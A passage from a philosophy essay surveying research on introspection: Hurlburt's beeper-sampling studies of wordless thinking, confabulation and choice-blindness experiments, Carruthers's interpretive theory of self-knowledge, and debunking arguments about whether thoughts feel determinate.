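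Because the beep is random, subjects don't choose which moment to examine. Someone who introspects in an armchair tends to wait for a complete thought and then examine it. Hurlburt and Akhter suspect that people use words to decide when a thought is complete, and therefore find words when they look. Sampling people at home or in the supermarket also avoids the artificial tasks of a laboratory, and subjects have little time to forget the experience before they write a quick note.

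Asking about a single moment helps keep subjects from generalising about their experience. A subject called Evelyn, who was holding a crystal coffee mug when the beeper sounded, told her interviewer that she always paid attention to that mug. The interviewer asked instead whether she had been noticing it when the beeper sounded, and she decided that she hadn't.

Repeating the cycle helps subjects set aside their theories, such as the common assumption that all thinking is in words. According to Hurlburt and Akhter, beginners often report inner speech, then learn with further practice that they had only assumed it must be there. The investigators try to set aside their own theories too, by asking whether a thought came in words, in pictures or in some other way.

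But training could also teach subjects what the investigator expects to hear. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that an interviewer might lead a subject who is struggling to describe a wordless experience, and that they can't guarantee they have avoided this. Hurlburt and his colleagues had carried out most of the DES studies at the time, and Hurlburt and Akhter called for more studies by unrelated investigators.

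### What Evelyn was wondering

At the moment of the beep, Evelyn was watching a television commercial for NetZero, an internet provider, and comparing its price with that of Cox Cable. In the interview she described her thought four times. The first two times, she said she was wondering how much cheaper NetZero was, the third time whether it was "actually cheaper", and the fourth time whether it was "really that much cheaper".

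The interviewer asked whether the thought had come in words or pictures. Evelyn turned up her palms, looking helpless, and said she was just thinking it. Hurlburt and Akhter find it significant that she kept changing her wording while, in their view, the meaning stayed the same. Subjects who report inner speech, by contrast, soon become confident about the exact words.

But the meaning changed slightly. If NetZero cost one cent less, the answer to the third question would be yes and the answer to the fourth would be no. The first two presuppose that NetZero is cheaper, which the third leaves open. Perhaps Evelyn had one of these questions in mind and worded it loosely, as people do in conversation. Or perhaps nothing in her experience settled which one she was asking. The interviewer didn't ask her to choose, so the transcript doesn't show that her thought was as definite as Hurlburt and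 Akhter believe.

Other subjects did choose between similar wordings. Dorothy, for example, was tired and dragging her feet noisily along a carpet. She was thinking two things at once, both without words: that she should pick up her feet because it sounded like an old lady, and that she should throw her dirty clothes in the pile. She said that "it sounds like an old lady" expressed the first thought better than "I sound like an old lady".

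*Unsymbolized thinking is a clearly defined phenomenon* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) answers a critic who asked whether such people know only what they are thinking about, and not what they are thinking. It gives the example of Abigail, who was expecting a lift from her friend Julio. She was wondering whether he would bring his truck or his car that afternoon, not merely thinking about the truck.

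### How common is it?

Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt published a study of 30 American students in 2008. They grouped students in large introductory psychology classes by their scores on a questionnaire about psychological distress, then picked students at random from the groups so that the sample would resemble the classes. Unsymbolized thinking occurred in 22 per cent of the sampled moments. It was one of the five most common kinds of experience, along with inner speech, visual imagery, feelings and attention to sensations.

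Students varied widely around this average. Eight of the 30 never reported unsymbolized thinking, while others reported it in as many as 80 per cent of their samples. If these reports are accurate, people's experience of thinking varies a good deal more than Schwitzgebel assumed when he argued from the disagreement at Santa Cruz. But we can't use the reports to show that he was wrong without assuming that subjects describe their experience correctly, which he doubts.

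Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, found that questionnaires produced frequencies of inner experience two to four times as high as DES did. At least one of the methods must be badly wrong. The questionnaires are more likely to be wrong, because people have to estimate from memory how often they talk to themselves, and a belief that all thinking is in words could easily inflate the estimate.

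### Melanie's chair and images too faint to find

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel tested the method together. According to Salon's *A penny for your deepest thoughts* (2008), they recruited a young woman to report her thoughts so that they could argue over whether to believe her. *Describing Inner Experience?* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2007) contains transcripts of their interviews with the woman, whom they call Melanie, along with boxes in which they dispute the details.

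Melanie began her account of her first beep by explaining that a chair from her university had arrived and that she was standing in her living room with it tipped onto its back legs. An observer could have confirmed this, but not what was in her experience when the beep sounded, which the interviewers then had to establish. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt considered DES more rigorous than old-fashioned introspection, while Schwitzgebel's general doubts about introspection extended to DES. The interviews could not settle this disagreement because neither man had an independent record of Melanie's experience to compare with what she told them.

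In the book, they discuss the difficulty, perhaps the impossibility, of telling an extremely faint image from no image at all. This matters a great deal for unsymbolized thinking. Hurlburt's policy is to ask only about what is obvious to the subject, so he declines to draw this distinction. But a report of thinking with *no* words or images seems to require it.

A century ago, investigators at Würzburg in Germany reported thoughts without images, and Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell replied that well-trained subjects could always find a faint image if they looked hard enough. Monson and Hurlburt reviewed these studies in 1993 and concluded that subjects at both laboratories had mostly described the same experience, which the investigators interpreted differently. Their conclusion gives some independent support to the reports, but not to the claim that they describe thinking without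 any imagery.

The philosopher Charles Siewert described a similar experience of his own. On his way to pay a restaurant bill, he thought that his book's topic had made him see examples of it everywhere, much as becoming a parent had once made him see babies everywhere. The thought was over by the time he reached the cashier, and he had said none of it to himself. William Robinson believes he has had such experiences too, but that they consist of a few key words, perhaps a vague picture, and a feeling of satisfaction at having thought of something interesting.

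According to Vicente and Jorba's *The Linguistic Determination of Conscious Thought Contents*, Hurlburt has allowed that unsymbolized thinking may come with some "sensory bits", as long as they don't form a coherent experience at the centre of attention. This concession makes the finding easier to believe. Such fragments could hardly convey a thought as specific as Abigail's, so even if Robinson is right about them, they don't explain how she knew what she was wondering.

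### Beeps in the brain scanner

Vicente and Jorba also report a neuroscientific check on Hurlburt's distinction between *inner speaking*, in which people feel that they are talking to themselves, and *inner hearing*, in which they feel that they are listening to their own voice. In 2014 Simone Kühn and colleagues combined DES with brain scans and found that inner speaking went with activity in areas that produce speech, and inner hearing with activity in areas that help us understand it. In *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique cite a 2016 study by Hurlburt and others, which found that brain activity differs between spontaneous inner speech and inner speech produced on demand. This is a good reason to sample people's inner speech and not just instruct them to produce it.

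These results suggest that trained subjects can tell two similar experiences apart. When Vicente and Jorba wrote, brain scans had provided no direct evidence of unsymbolized thinking. Even if researchers found a pattern of brain activity specific to it, this would confirm only that Evelyn had been thinking without words, not that she had been wondering about the price of cable.

Michael Tye and Briggs Wright suggested that the beep hides imagery that was present just before it. Vicente and Jorba answer that the beep should then hide everyone's imagery at least sometimes, yet some people never report unsymbolized thinking. Their conclusion does not follow, because the beep might hide only faint images, and people differ in how vivid their images are.

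### Did Diane work out what she was thinking?

Peter Carruthers proposed in 1996 that subjects infer their wordless thoughts without realizing they are inferring them. One of Hurlburt's subjects, Diane, was looking at a box of breakfast cereal in a supermarket and reported wondering wordlessly whether to buy it, and thinking that she seldom ate breakfast, that the cereal might go to waste and that it was expensive. Carruthers points out that anyone who knew Diane's habits and saw her looking at the price would have guessed the same. He accepts that people have thoughts without words or images, but denies that these thoughts are conscious. On his view, Diane had no direct access to her thoughts and quickly inferred what they probably were.

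Hurlburt and Akhter reply that we should expect people who invent an explanation to invent a plausible one. But many subjects believe thinking without words is impossible and are embarrassed to report it. Diane could easily have claimed to be talking to herself or feeling uneasy about the price. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique add that the same people report inner speech at other beeps, and ask why they would be under an illusion on some occasions but not others.

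These replies support the claim that the thoughts were wordless better than they support subjects' reports of what the thoughts were about. Suppose Diane inferred from the situation that she had been thinking about waste and expense, then looked for words or images and found none. She would be just as surprised as Hurlburt's subjects are, and it would not be odd for her to report inner speech on other occasions, when she did find words.

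Hurlburt has better evidence against Carruthers. In a reply to him, Hurlburt (2009) notes that some subjects at first claimed to have observed their own attitudes, but later accepted that these had only been part of the background. He agrees that they had probably inferred those attitudes as they infer other people's. But subjects don't withdraw their reports of unsymbolized thinking in this way. So the interviews seem able to expose some inferences, although one that was quick and convincing enough might go undetected.

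Some of the reports are also hard to predict from the circumstances. An observer might guess that Dorothy was thinking about her noisy feet, but would have less reason to guess that she was also thinking about her laundry. Researchers could test Carruthers's proposal by telling other people everything about a subject's situation and habits and asking them to guess the thought. If their guesses were much less accurate than good inference should be, the subject must have relied on something else.

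Jorba's *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?* raises a related problem for the view that people learn what they are thinking from their inner speech. Some people report little or no inner speech, and it is hard to believe that they don't know what they think. Carruthers answers that they can know it by interpreting other evidence. Even if he is right, the thoughts they infer may or may not have definite contents, so his answer doesn't directly support Quine.

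### Sentences that stop before the sound

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept the reports and explain them as inner speech that stops early. On a common theory, a speaker forms an intention to express something, then chooses meanings and grammar, then sounds, and then sends instructions to the muscles. At each stage the brain predicts the result so that it can detect mistakes. If it blocks the instructions to the muscles, the speaker may still experience the predicted sound, which is the inner voice. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique propose that an unsymbolized thought occurs when the process stops after the meaning and grammar are ready but before the sounds are, so that the speaker experiences only the predicted meaning.

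Studies of slips of the tongue give some support to predictions of meaning. Vicente and Jorba mention Gerald Ford, who praised "the great people of Israel" in a speech to the president of Egypt and at once corrected himself. People can correct such errors within about 300 milliseconds, which seems too fast if they must first hear what they said. They also catch most of their errors when noise drowns out their voice. But a system could check meanings without making them conscious, so these findings don't show that anyone experiences a meaning by itself.

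Intermediate cases make the proposal more attractive. Some of Hurlburt's subjects report inner sentences with a missing word, such as "That is a very strong ... maybe it is a gas leak!", with a pause in place of "odor". Others report the rhythm and tone of inner speech without any words. Unsymbolized thinking could be the next step, with the rhythm missing too. It usually seems to come all at once, which Vicente and Martínez-Manrique explain by saying that a sentence takes time to pronounce even if its meaning doesn't take time to grasp.

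They also argue that Dorothy's thought must have had the grammar of her language, because she could tell "it sounds" from "I sound". This is less convincing, because one version is about a noise and the other is about Dorothy. Any system of thought that could represent both would have to distinguish them, whether or not it used English grammar.

If the proposal is right, unsymbolized thinking supports only part of what Horgan, Tienson and Pitt claim about the experience of thinking. It suggests that thinking can have an experiential character that isn't sensory. But Vicente and Martínez-Manrique expect that another wordless thought, about something else, will strike Evelyn as the same kind of experience. The experience would then be too general to determine what either thought was about. They say this is a guess, though Evelyn was surprised at thinking without words, not at what it was like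 to wonder about cable.

Vicente and Jorba think that language fixes the content instead, and that a conscious thought gets its content from the meanings of the words that would express it and the way grammar combines them. For example, before we put a thought about a ring on a finger into words, we may represent the ring as fitting *tightly*, but the English sentence "The ring is on the finger" is also true if the ring is loose. They think the conscious thought has the content of the sentence, even when the thought is wordless. They also explore the bolder idea that unconscious thoughts have no determinate content until the language system provides it.

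The idea that a thought gets its meaning from words is an alternative to Pitt's view that the experience of a thought is its content. But that idea explains determinacy only if words have determinate meanings, which Quine and Davidson deny. If "rabbit" has several equally good interpretations, so does a thought that gets its meaning from "rabbit".

### A question that interviewers don't ask

The sampled reports make the simplest version of Dennett's suggestion less plausible. Abigail noticed no words or pictures, but she had no doubt that she was wondering about a car and a truck. Dennett could answer that she had put her thought into words by the time she described it, so the definiteness might come from the description. He could also answer, following Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's account, that the language system had already shaped the thought. He would then have to say that language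 can give people the impression of definiteness even when they notice no words.

But Abigail's report is definite about the distinctions people ordinarily draw. Her thought was about Julio, not another friend, and about his truck, not a van. Quine's rival interpretations preserve these differences, because a proxy function gives the truck and the van different stand-ins. No interviewer asks whether the thought was about a truck or a truck stage. If one did, Abigail would presumably say she meant the truck, and her answer would be true on either interpretation, just as Searle's was.

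The question would also break the rules of the method, because it would introduce a philosophical distinction that had probably not occurred to Abigail before the beep. Her answer might describe what she thought of the distinction during the interview. Hurlburt's subjects may well experience their thoughts as definite in everyday ways, but their reports give no sign that, before someone asks, they also have the impression of thinking about a truck *as opposed to* a truck stage.

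## Experiments in which people misreport their reasons and attitudes

Carruthers's suggestion that Diane worked out what she was thinking in front of the cereal box comes from a general theory of how people know their own minds. Much of his evidence consists of experiments on *confabulation*, in which people give a false account of their own minds or reasons without noticing that they are making it up.

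In the best-known of these experiments, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because people who are shopping around hold off on what they see first. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly. Many looked worried by that question. Nisbett and Wilson don't list the reasons shoppers gave, but any reason that cited better quality was mistaken, since the stockings did not differ.

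Another of their studies does record people's reasons. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words and later named examples from various categories, such as detergents. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students gave reasons such as that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

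Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their judgments. Instead, usually without realising it, they infer what would plausibly lead someone to respond that way, using theories they share with everyone else. In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. But 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is obvious and plausible. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will correctly give that as the reason, as would a bystander asked to explain the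 dislike.

The results are weaker evidence about individuals than about groups. If 10 per cent of students give an answer such as "Tide" without the cue and 20 per cent give it with the cue, about half of those who gave it after the cue would have done so anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the true explanation. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that shoppers might have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly, and that people might report their reasons more accurately if they were trained, or if they were interrupted while deciding.

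*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stockings case by confusing the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and settled on the last, without knowing that its place in the row had influenced her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't show that the shoppers' explanations were correct, because someone who says why she chose a pair of stockings is making a claim about causes.

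### Explaining a choice one did not make

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported a case in which they knew the cause of an individual choice. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, so each half saw only what appeared on the opposite side. Only the left half could speak. Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed the left half a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene, then asked the patient to point to related pictures. The right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and the left hand pointed to a shovel. When the researchers asked why, the patient answered that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

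The speaking half of the brain had seen the hand point to the shovel but had not seen the snow. According to NEJM Clinician, Gazzaniga hypothesizes that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even if it gets the reasons wrong. The patient's answer shows that a made-up explanation can come as readily as a true one. But in an undamaged brain, the speaking half would have had access to information about the snow, so the case can't show how often healthy people make up their reasons.

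Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to produce the same kind of explanation in healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice, but in three of those six the experimenter used sleight of hand to substitute the photograph of the other woman. Participants immediately noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps. Counting every later report of suspicion, they detected no more than 26 per cent, and they did no better when the two women looked very different.

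Participants who had not noticed the swap explained a choice they had never made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so that feature can't have been their reason. A few explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Many were too general to tell either way because they mentioned features every face has, such as eyes or a nose.

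The false explanations were also hard to distinguish from the true ones. Raters who didn't know which were which found them equally detailed, emotional and confident. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 participants, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. The researchers then compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of meaning. They found very few differences, and none that would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons, although the same methods readily distinguished men's explanations from women's.

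Johansson and his colleagues suggest that people may make up their explanations even when nobody has swapped the photographs. People gave similar explanations whether or not the photographs had been swapped, which is some evidence for this, but participants may instead have forgotten which face they chose. They had seen each pair for only a few seconds and had no reason to expect a trick. If they had forgotten, they would naturally look at the photograph in their hand and say what was attractive about it. They would then be wrong about which face they had chosen but right that they liked the woman's eyes. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that just after an experimenter passes off a rejected option as a person's choice, the person's preference for it even increases.

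### Arguing for the other side

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues in Swedish politics, such as whether the government should forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail as a way to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden patch of glue had pulled away a slip of paper and exposed new wording underneath. Two of the statements they now read aloud meant the opposite of the ones they had rated, so a person who had wanted to forbid surveillance appeared to have wanted to permit it.

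Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. They can't just have overlooked a word, because the experimenter summed up the reversed opinion in a question before asking them to explain it. Independent raters judged that 53 per cent of all participants had argued unequivocally against their original position at least once. People with strong views on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but even reversals of the most extreme ratings, 1 and 9, went unnoticed about a third of the time.

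Hall and his colleagues consider two unwelcome explanations. The participants may have had no real attitudes about the most prominent moral issues in the country, or the rating scale may have failed to capture their attitudes. A third possibility is that many people can see some merit in both sides of such a question, and the side they take depends on which considerations come to mind. In that case there may be no fact about whether a given person was really for or against surveillance. That would make the person's attitude to the proposal indeterminate, but the proposal itself could still be definite. Forbidding surveillance and permitting it are different policies, and participants understood which one they were defending at each moment.

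### Carruthers's theory

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, proposes a single explanation for all such results. People use a *mindreading* faculty to work out what others think from what they say and do. He believes this faculty is also their only means of knowing their own judgments, decisions and desires. In his view, it has no direct access to these, so it relies on sensory evidence, which in one's own case includes inner speech and mental images as well as one's behaviour and circumstances. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Opacity of Mind* calls him the heir of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that people find out about themselves, in principle, in the same ways as they find out about others.

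Carruthers's main example comes from experiments in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. The experimenters lead some students to think they have little choice, and have others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Afterwards, only the students who think they chose freely report weaker opposition to higher fees, or even support for them. In a similar experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants whose reported opinions had shifted said they had held the same opinion a week earlier, although their earlier answers showed otherwise.

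According to Carruthers, the students feel bad because they interpret themselves as having freely done something harmful. On the questionnaire, they imagine giving various answers and choose the one that feels right because it makes the essay seem less harmful. They use the first question that lets them feel better. If the first question is about how important tuition fees are, they say the issue is unimportant, and then report that they oppose the increase as much as ever. Carruthers argues that they can't have direct access to their real opinion. If they did, they would know they were lying on the questionnaire, and that should make them feel worse.

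He rejects the simpler explanation that the students change their minds. His reasons are that their opinions don't shift unless somebody gives them a chance to express one, and that he sees no plausible way for a question to produce a new belief. He seems to reject it too quickly. People often make up their minds only when somebody asks them, and discomfort could bias the opinion they form. Their answer would then be a correct report of a new opinion. This explanation also fits the effect of question order, because students who had already relieved their discomfort by calling the issue unimportant would have no motive to change their opinion. The experiments show that discomfort can easily shift what people say they believe, but it is less clear that what they say differs from what they believe at the time.

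Carruthers also has to explain why people feel that they know their thoughts directly. He suggests that the mindreading faculty contains two simple rules:

1. If someone thinks they are in a certain mental state, they are in it.
2. If someone thinks they are not in a certain mental state, they are not in it.

These are useful shortcuts for understanding other people, who are usually right when they tell us what they want or believe. When we apply them to ourselves, they keep us from considering that we might be wrong and from having second thoughts. If a friend says something ambiguous or suspicious, we may notice and stop to consider what the friend meant. With our own inner speech, the faculty stops at its first interpretation, so we never notice that we have interpreted anything.

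The theory predicts that misleading evidence about our own behaviour should mislead us about our attitudes, as the essay experiments suggest it does. It also predicts that our mistakes about ourselves should resemble our mistakes about others, and that people who have trouble understanding other minds should have similar trouble with their own. Carruthers cites studies of autism and schizophrenia on this point. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's work with children also fits the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that children who have just discovered that an experimenter tricked them can't say what they had falsely believed until about the age at which they can attribute false beliefs to other people. The evidence for such parallels remains contentious, according to the encyclopedia.

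Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman have argued instead that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes know their thoughts directly. Carruthers objects that nobody has explained when each happens, and that people confabulate about ordinary thoughts when direct access should have been easy. A philosopher who commented on his essay raised a problem for Carruthers's own view. To treat the inner sentence "Fees should not rise" as a sign of what I believe, I need some reason to think that my inner speech matches my beliefs. It is hard to see how I could have checked this without knowing some of my beliefs in another way. Carruthers could answer that we learn from other people that assertions usually express beliefs, and then apply this to ourselves.

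The same commentator noted that a list of errors doesn't show that people know their own thoughts no better than they know other people's. To show that, researchers would have to compare what people say about themselves with what well-informed observers say about them.

### When people get it right

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students but added an interview. For one of each student's three swapped choices, the experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them see it. She asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, picture the two photographs again as they had looked then, and describe what happened step by step. She never asked *why* the student had chosen the face. For the other two swaps, the student looked at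 the photograph and gave reasons, as in the original experiment.

| How the student responded to the swap | With the interview | Without the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| Said later, unprompted, that this photograph had seemed odd | 9 | 4 |
| Gave a weaker sign of having noticed | 3 | 7 |
| Never noticed | 5 | 32 |
| All swaps | 25 | 48 |

Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interview and 33 per cent without one. The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped and might have given hints without meaning to. A more basic problem is that the interview also helped students remember the face. Someone who has spent half an hour recalling a woman's eyes and mouth can more easily notice a different woman, whether or not they correctly described how they chose. The result supports the suspicion that poor memory explains much of the original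 effect. It doesn't confirm what students said about their reasons, because Petitmengin and her colleagues had no independent record of those reasons.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did have an independent measure of how people made their choices. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, comparing them in a table of nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A computer model then calculated from these choices how much weight the person had given to each feature. Participants separately reported how much they had cared about each one. The correlation between reported and calculated weights is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of choices between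 films. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation, the average prediction was only 0.44.

Some participants made this easy by basing their decisions on a single feature, but the correlations remained high when these participants were excluded, at 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their overall method, such as whether they had weighed several features against each other or only counted advantages. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

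The researchers also paid a second group to study a participant's choices and work out how that person had made them. These observers did fairly well, but the participants did better. For homes, participants' reports of their own weights explained about twice as much of the variation in the calculated weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films about five times as much. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the five studies, which included 1,144 people, against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices only by theories they share with outsiders.

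The study doesn't overturn Nisbett and Wilson's findings about stockings. Its participants saw every relevant feature labelled in a table, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The shoppers choosing stockings had no label pointing out position as a feature. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real influences were conspicuous and plausible.

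It does not refute Carruthers either. Morris and his colleagues think that participants probably knew their own decision processes by introspection, but they allow that participants may have drawn on other private knowledge. Carruthers can say that this knowledge included inner speech. A participant who kept thinking "That one's too small" had heard this inner sentence many times, which the observer never did. His theory therefore predicts that people will usually know themselves better than observers do. A remaining advantage could count against him only if the experiment also gave observers the participant's inner speech and images.

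### From reasons to what one is thinking

A shopper who is wrong about *why* she judged the right-hand stockings to be the best still knows *that* she did. Nisbett and Wilson insisted on this difference. They denied that people observe the processes that lead to their judgments, but they accepted that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having, and that they know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They wrote that some private facts "can be known with near certainty".

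The later experiments don't close this gap. The swapped photographs concern a choice made moments earlier, and the survey and the essays concern opinions held over time. Someone who defends surveillance after her answer is reversed is wrong about what she answered a few minutes ago, but nothing suggests that she is wrong about what she is thinking as she speaks, for example that surveillance might prevent an attack. Schwitzgebel also doubts reports of current experience, but he argues for that separately.

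These experiments bear on current thoughts only if people find out what they are thinking in the same way as they find out why they acted. Carruthers argues that they do, because hardly any judgments, decisions or other attitudes are conscious. When the sentence "The rabbit has gone" runs through someone's head, he holds that only the sentence is conscious, though most people would say that the person is consciously judging that the rabbit has gone. On his view, the inner sentence expresses an unconscious judgment, much as a spoken sentence would, and the person has to work out from the sentence what the judgment is. If he is right, people could make the kind of mistake found in the experiments about any of their current thoughts.

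One could accept the results of every experiment in this section and still reject that premise. Horgan and Tienson, for example, would say that thinking the sentence with understanding can itself be the conscious thought. The wordless thoughts that Hurlburt's subjects reported are also a problem for the premise, unless the subjects inferred them, as Carruthers thinks Diane did. The stocking and photograph experiments do not settle this dispute, because neither tested whether people knew what they were thinking at that moment.

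Even if we grant the premise, the experiments would not show that thoughts are indeterminate. When Carruthers says that the students misreport their opinion of tuition fees, he assumes that they have a real opinion that differs from their report. On his theory thoughts are hidden, but a hidden thought can be definite, just as the number of rabbits in medieval England was definite although we don't know it. Quine's followers can also accept that the students' reports are false. A proxy function keeps false sentences false, so the students are wrong about their opinion whichever interpretation of "tuition fees" we adopt.

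Carruthers's theory matters more for Searle's claim to know that he means rabbits and not rabbit stages. If the theory is right, Searle knows this only by interpreting his own inner speech, and his certainty comes partly from a rule that would make him equally certain if he had misinterpreted it.

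## Whether felt determinacy could itself be an illusion

If Carruthers is right, Searle would feel just as certain of what he means if he had misinterpreted himself. This suggests a *debunking argument*, which attacks the grounds for a belief and not the belief itself. Suppose somebody believes in ghosts only because their parents did, and would have believed in them whether or not there were any. The belief may be true, but the fact that this person holds it is no evidence of ghosts. The corresponding argument about thought has two premises and a conclusion:

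1. People would judge that their thoughts are determinate whether or not they were.
2. If people would make a judgment whether or not it was true, the fact that they make it is no evidence that it is true.
3. So the fact that people judge their thoughts to be determinate is no evidence that they are.

The first premise already has some support, since "I mean rabbits" comes out true on rival interpretations and the Newtonians noticed nothing wrong with "mass". In *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be*, Wright (2002) describes another consideration that an opponent of everyday psychology might raise. People who learn to talk about beliefs and desires get into the habit of announcing their own, and the announcements mostly make sense of what they do. What seems self-evident to them may only be an effect of this training. The training would presumably have the same effect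 even if several interpretations of their thoughts were equally good, because parents and teachers can correct only what they see and hear.

Arithmetic provides another reason. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Paul Boghossian (2015) says that no special feel distinguishes having the concept of plus from having the concept of quus, the function that matches addition except for very large numbers. If he is right, people who are sure they mean plus are not responding to such a feel.

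The words "whether or not" cause a difficulty, however. According to causal theories of content, the physical facts fix what people think about. If they do so necessarily, thoughts could not become indeterminate while everything physical stayed the same. Yet the first premise seems to be about what people would judge in that case, which is as hard to say as what they would believe if seven were not prime. We can avoid the difficulty by asking how strongly each hypothesis predicts the impression people actually have.

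### The argument as odds

Odds compare how likely two hypotheses are. Odds of 1 to 1 mean that they are equally likely, and odds of 5 to 1 mean that the first is five times as likely as the second. When new evidence comes in, we multiply the old odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(felt determinacy, given determinacy) / P(felt determinacy, given indeterminacy)

Here P stands for probability. The table starts from even odds and compares two pairs of figures.

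| | P given determinacy | P given indeterminacy | Ratio | New odds on determinacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The impression is equally likely either way | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The impression is much less likely if thought is indeterminate | 0.95 | 0.19 | 5 | 5 to 1 |

These figures are only illustrations. A follower of Quine would make the two probabilities equal, because the rival interpretations fit everything people say and do, including their reports that their thoughts are definite. Terence Horgan would make the second very low, since he thinks the impression comes from an experience that only determinate thoughts involve. A supporter of a causal theory could accept equal probabilities and remain confident, because they leave the odds unchanged. Someone who already had good reason to put the odds at 9 to 1 can keep them there.

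Both rows of the table may be right, but about different questions. When the baseball players asked Dennett, he noticed that he had not definitely meant either "safe" or "out". If people usually notice such things, a firm impression of having meant one of two familiar alternatives is good evidence that they did. But people feel no hesitation between the rival interpretations Quine describes, so they have nothing to notice. Abigail's impression can therefore be evidence that she was wondering about Julio's truck rather than his car, without being evidence that she was wondering about the truck rather than its proxy.

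One might object that the debunking argument proves too much. A brain in a vat, fed the right signals by a computer, would believe that it had hands. Yet few people conclude from this that seeing one's hands is no evidence of having them. What we see doesn't favour having hands over being a brain in a vat, but it strongly favours having hands over having lost them in an accident. We ignore the vat because it was far-fetched to begin with.

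Someone who believes in determinacy can try to dismiss Quine's hypothesis as far-fetched, just like the story of the vat. But that story adds a computer and an elaborate deception to the world, while Quine only denies that there is a further fact about what people mean. Anyone who calls his hypothesis far-fetched needs a reason other than the impression that thought is determinate, because the value of that impression as evidence is in question.

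### Pautz's duplicates

Horgan and George Graham do rely on that impression. They hold that people know what they mean because "there is something it is like to think a determinate thought", and they call determinacy "just obvious". Pautz replies that his duplicates of us, who lack only cognitive phenomenology, would call it obvious too, and by Horgan and Graham's own theory they would be wrong. He concludes that Horgan and Graham should regard introspection as "highly fallible" on this question. Pautz himself doesn't think the duplicates would be wrong, because in his view sensory experience makes thoughts determinate, and the duplicates have the same sensory experience as we do.

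The argument doesn't require the laws of nature to allow such duplicates. When Uriah Kriegel asked about this, Pautz answered that they only have to be possible in the broadest sense. Horgan and Graham could deny even that, and say that anyone otherwise exactly like us must have cognitive phenomenology too. But this would be hard for Horgan to defend because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has himself argued for cognitive phenomenology on the ground that we can conceive of beings who lack only cognitive phenomenology, and that their experience would differ from ours.

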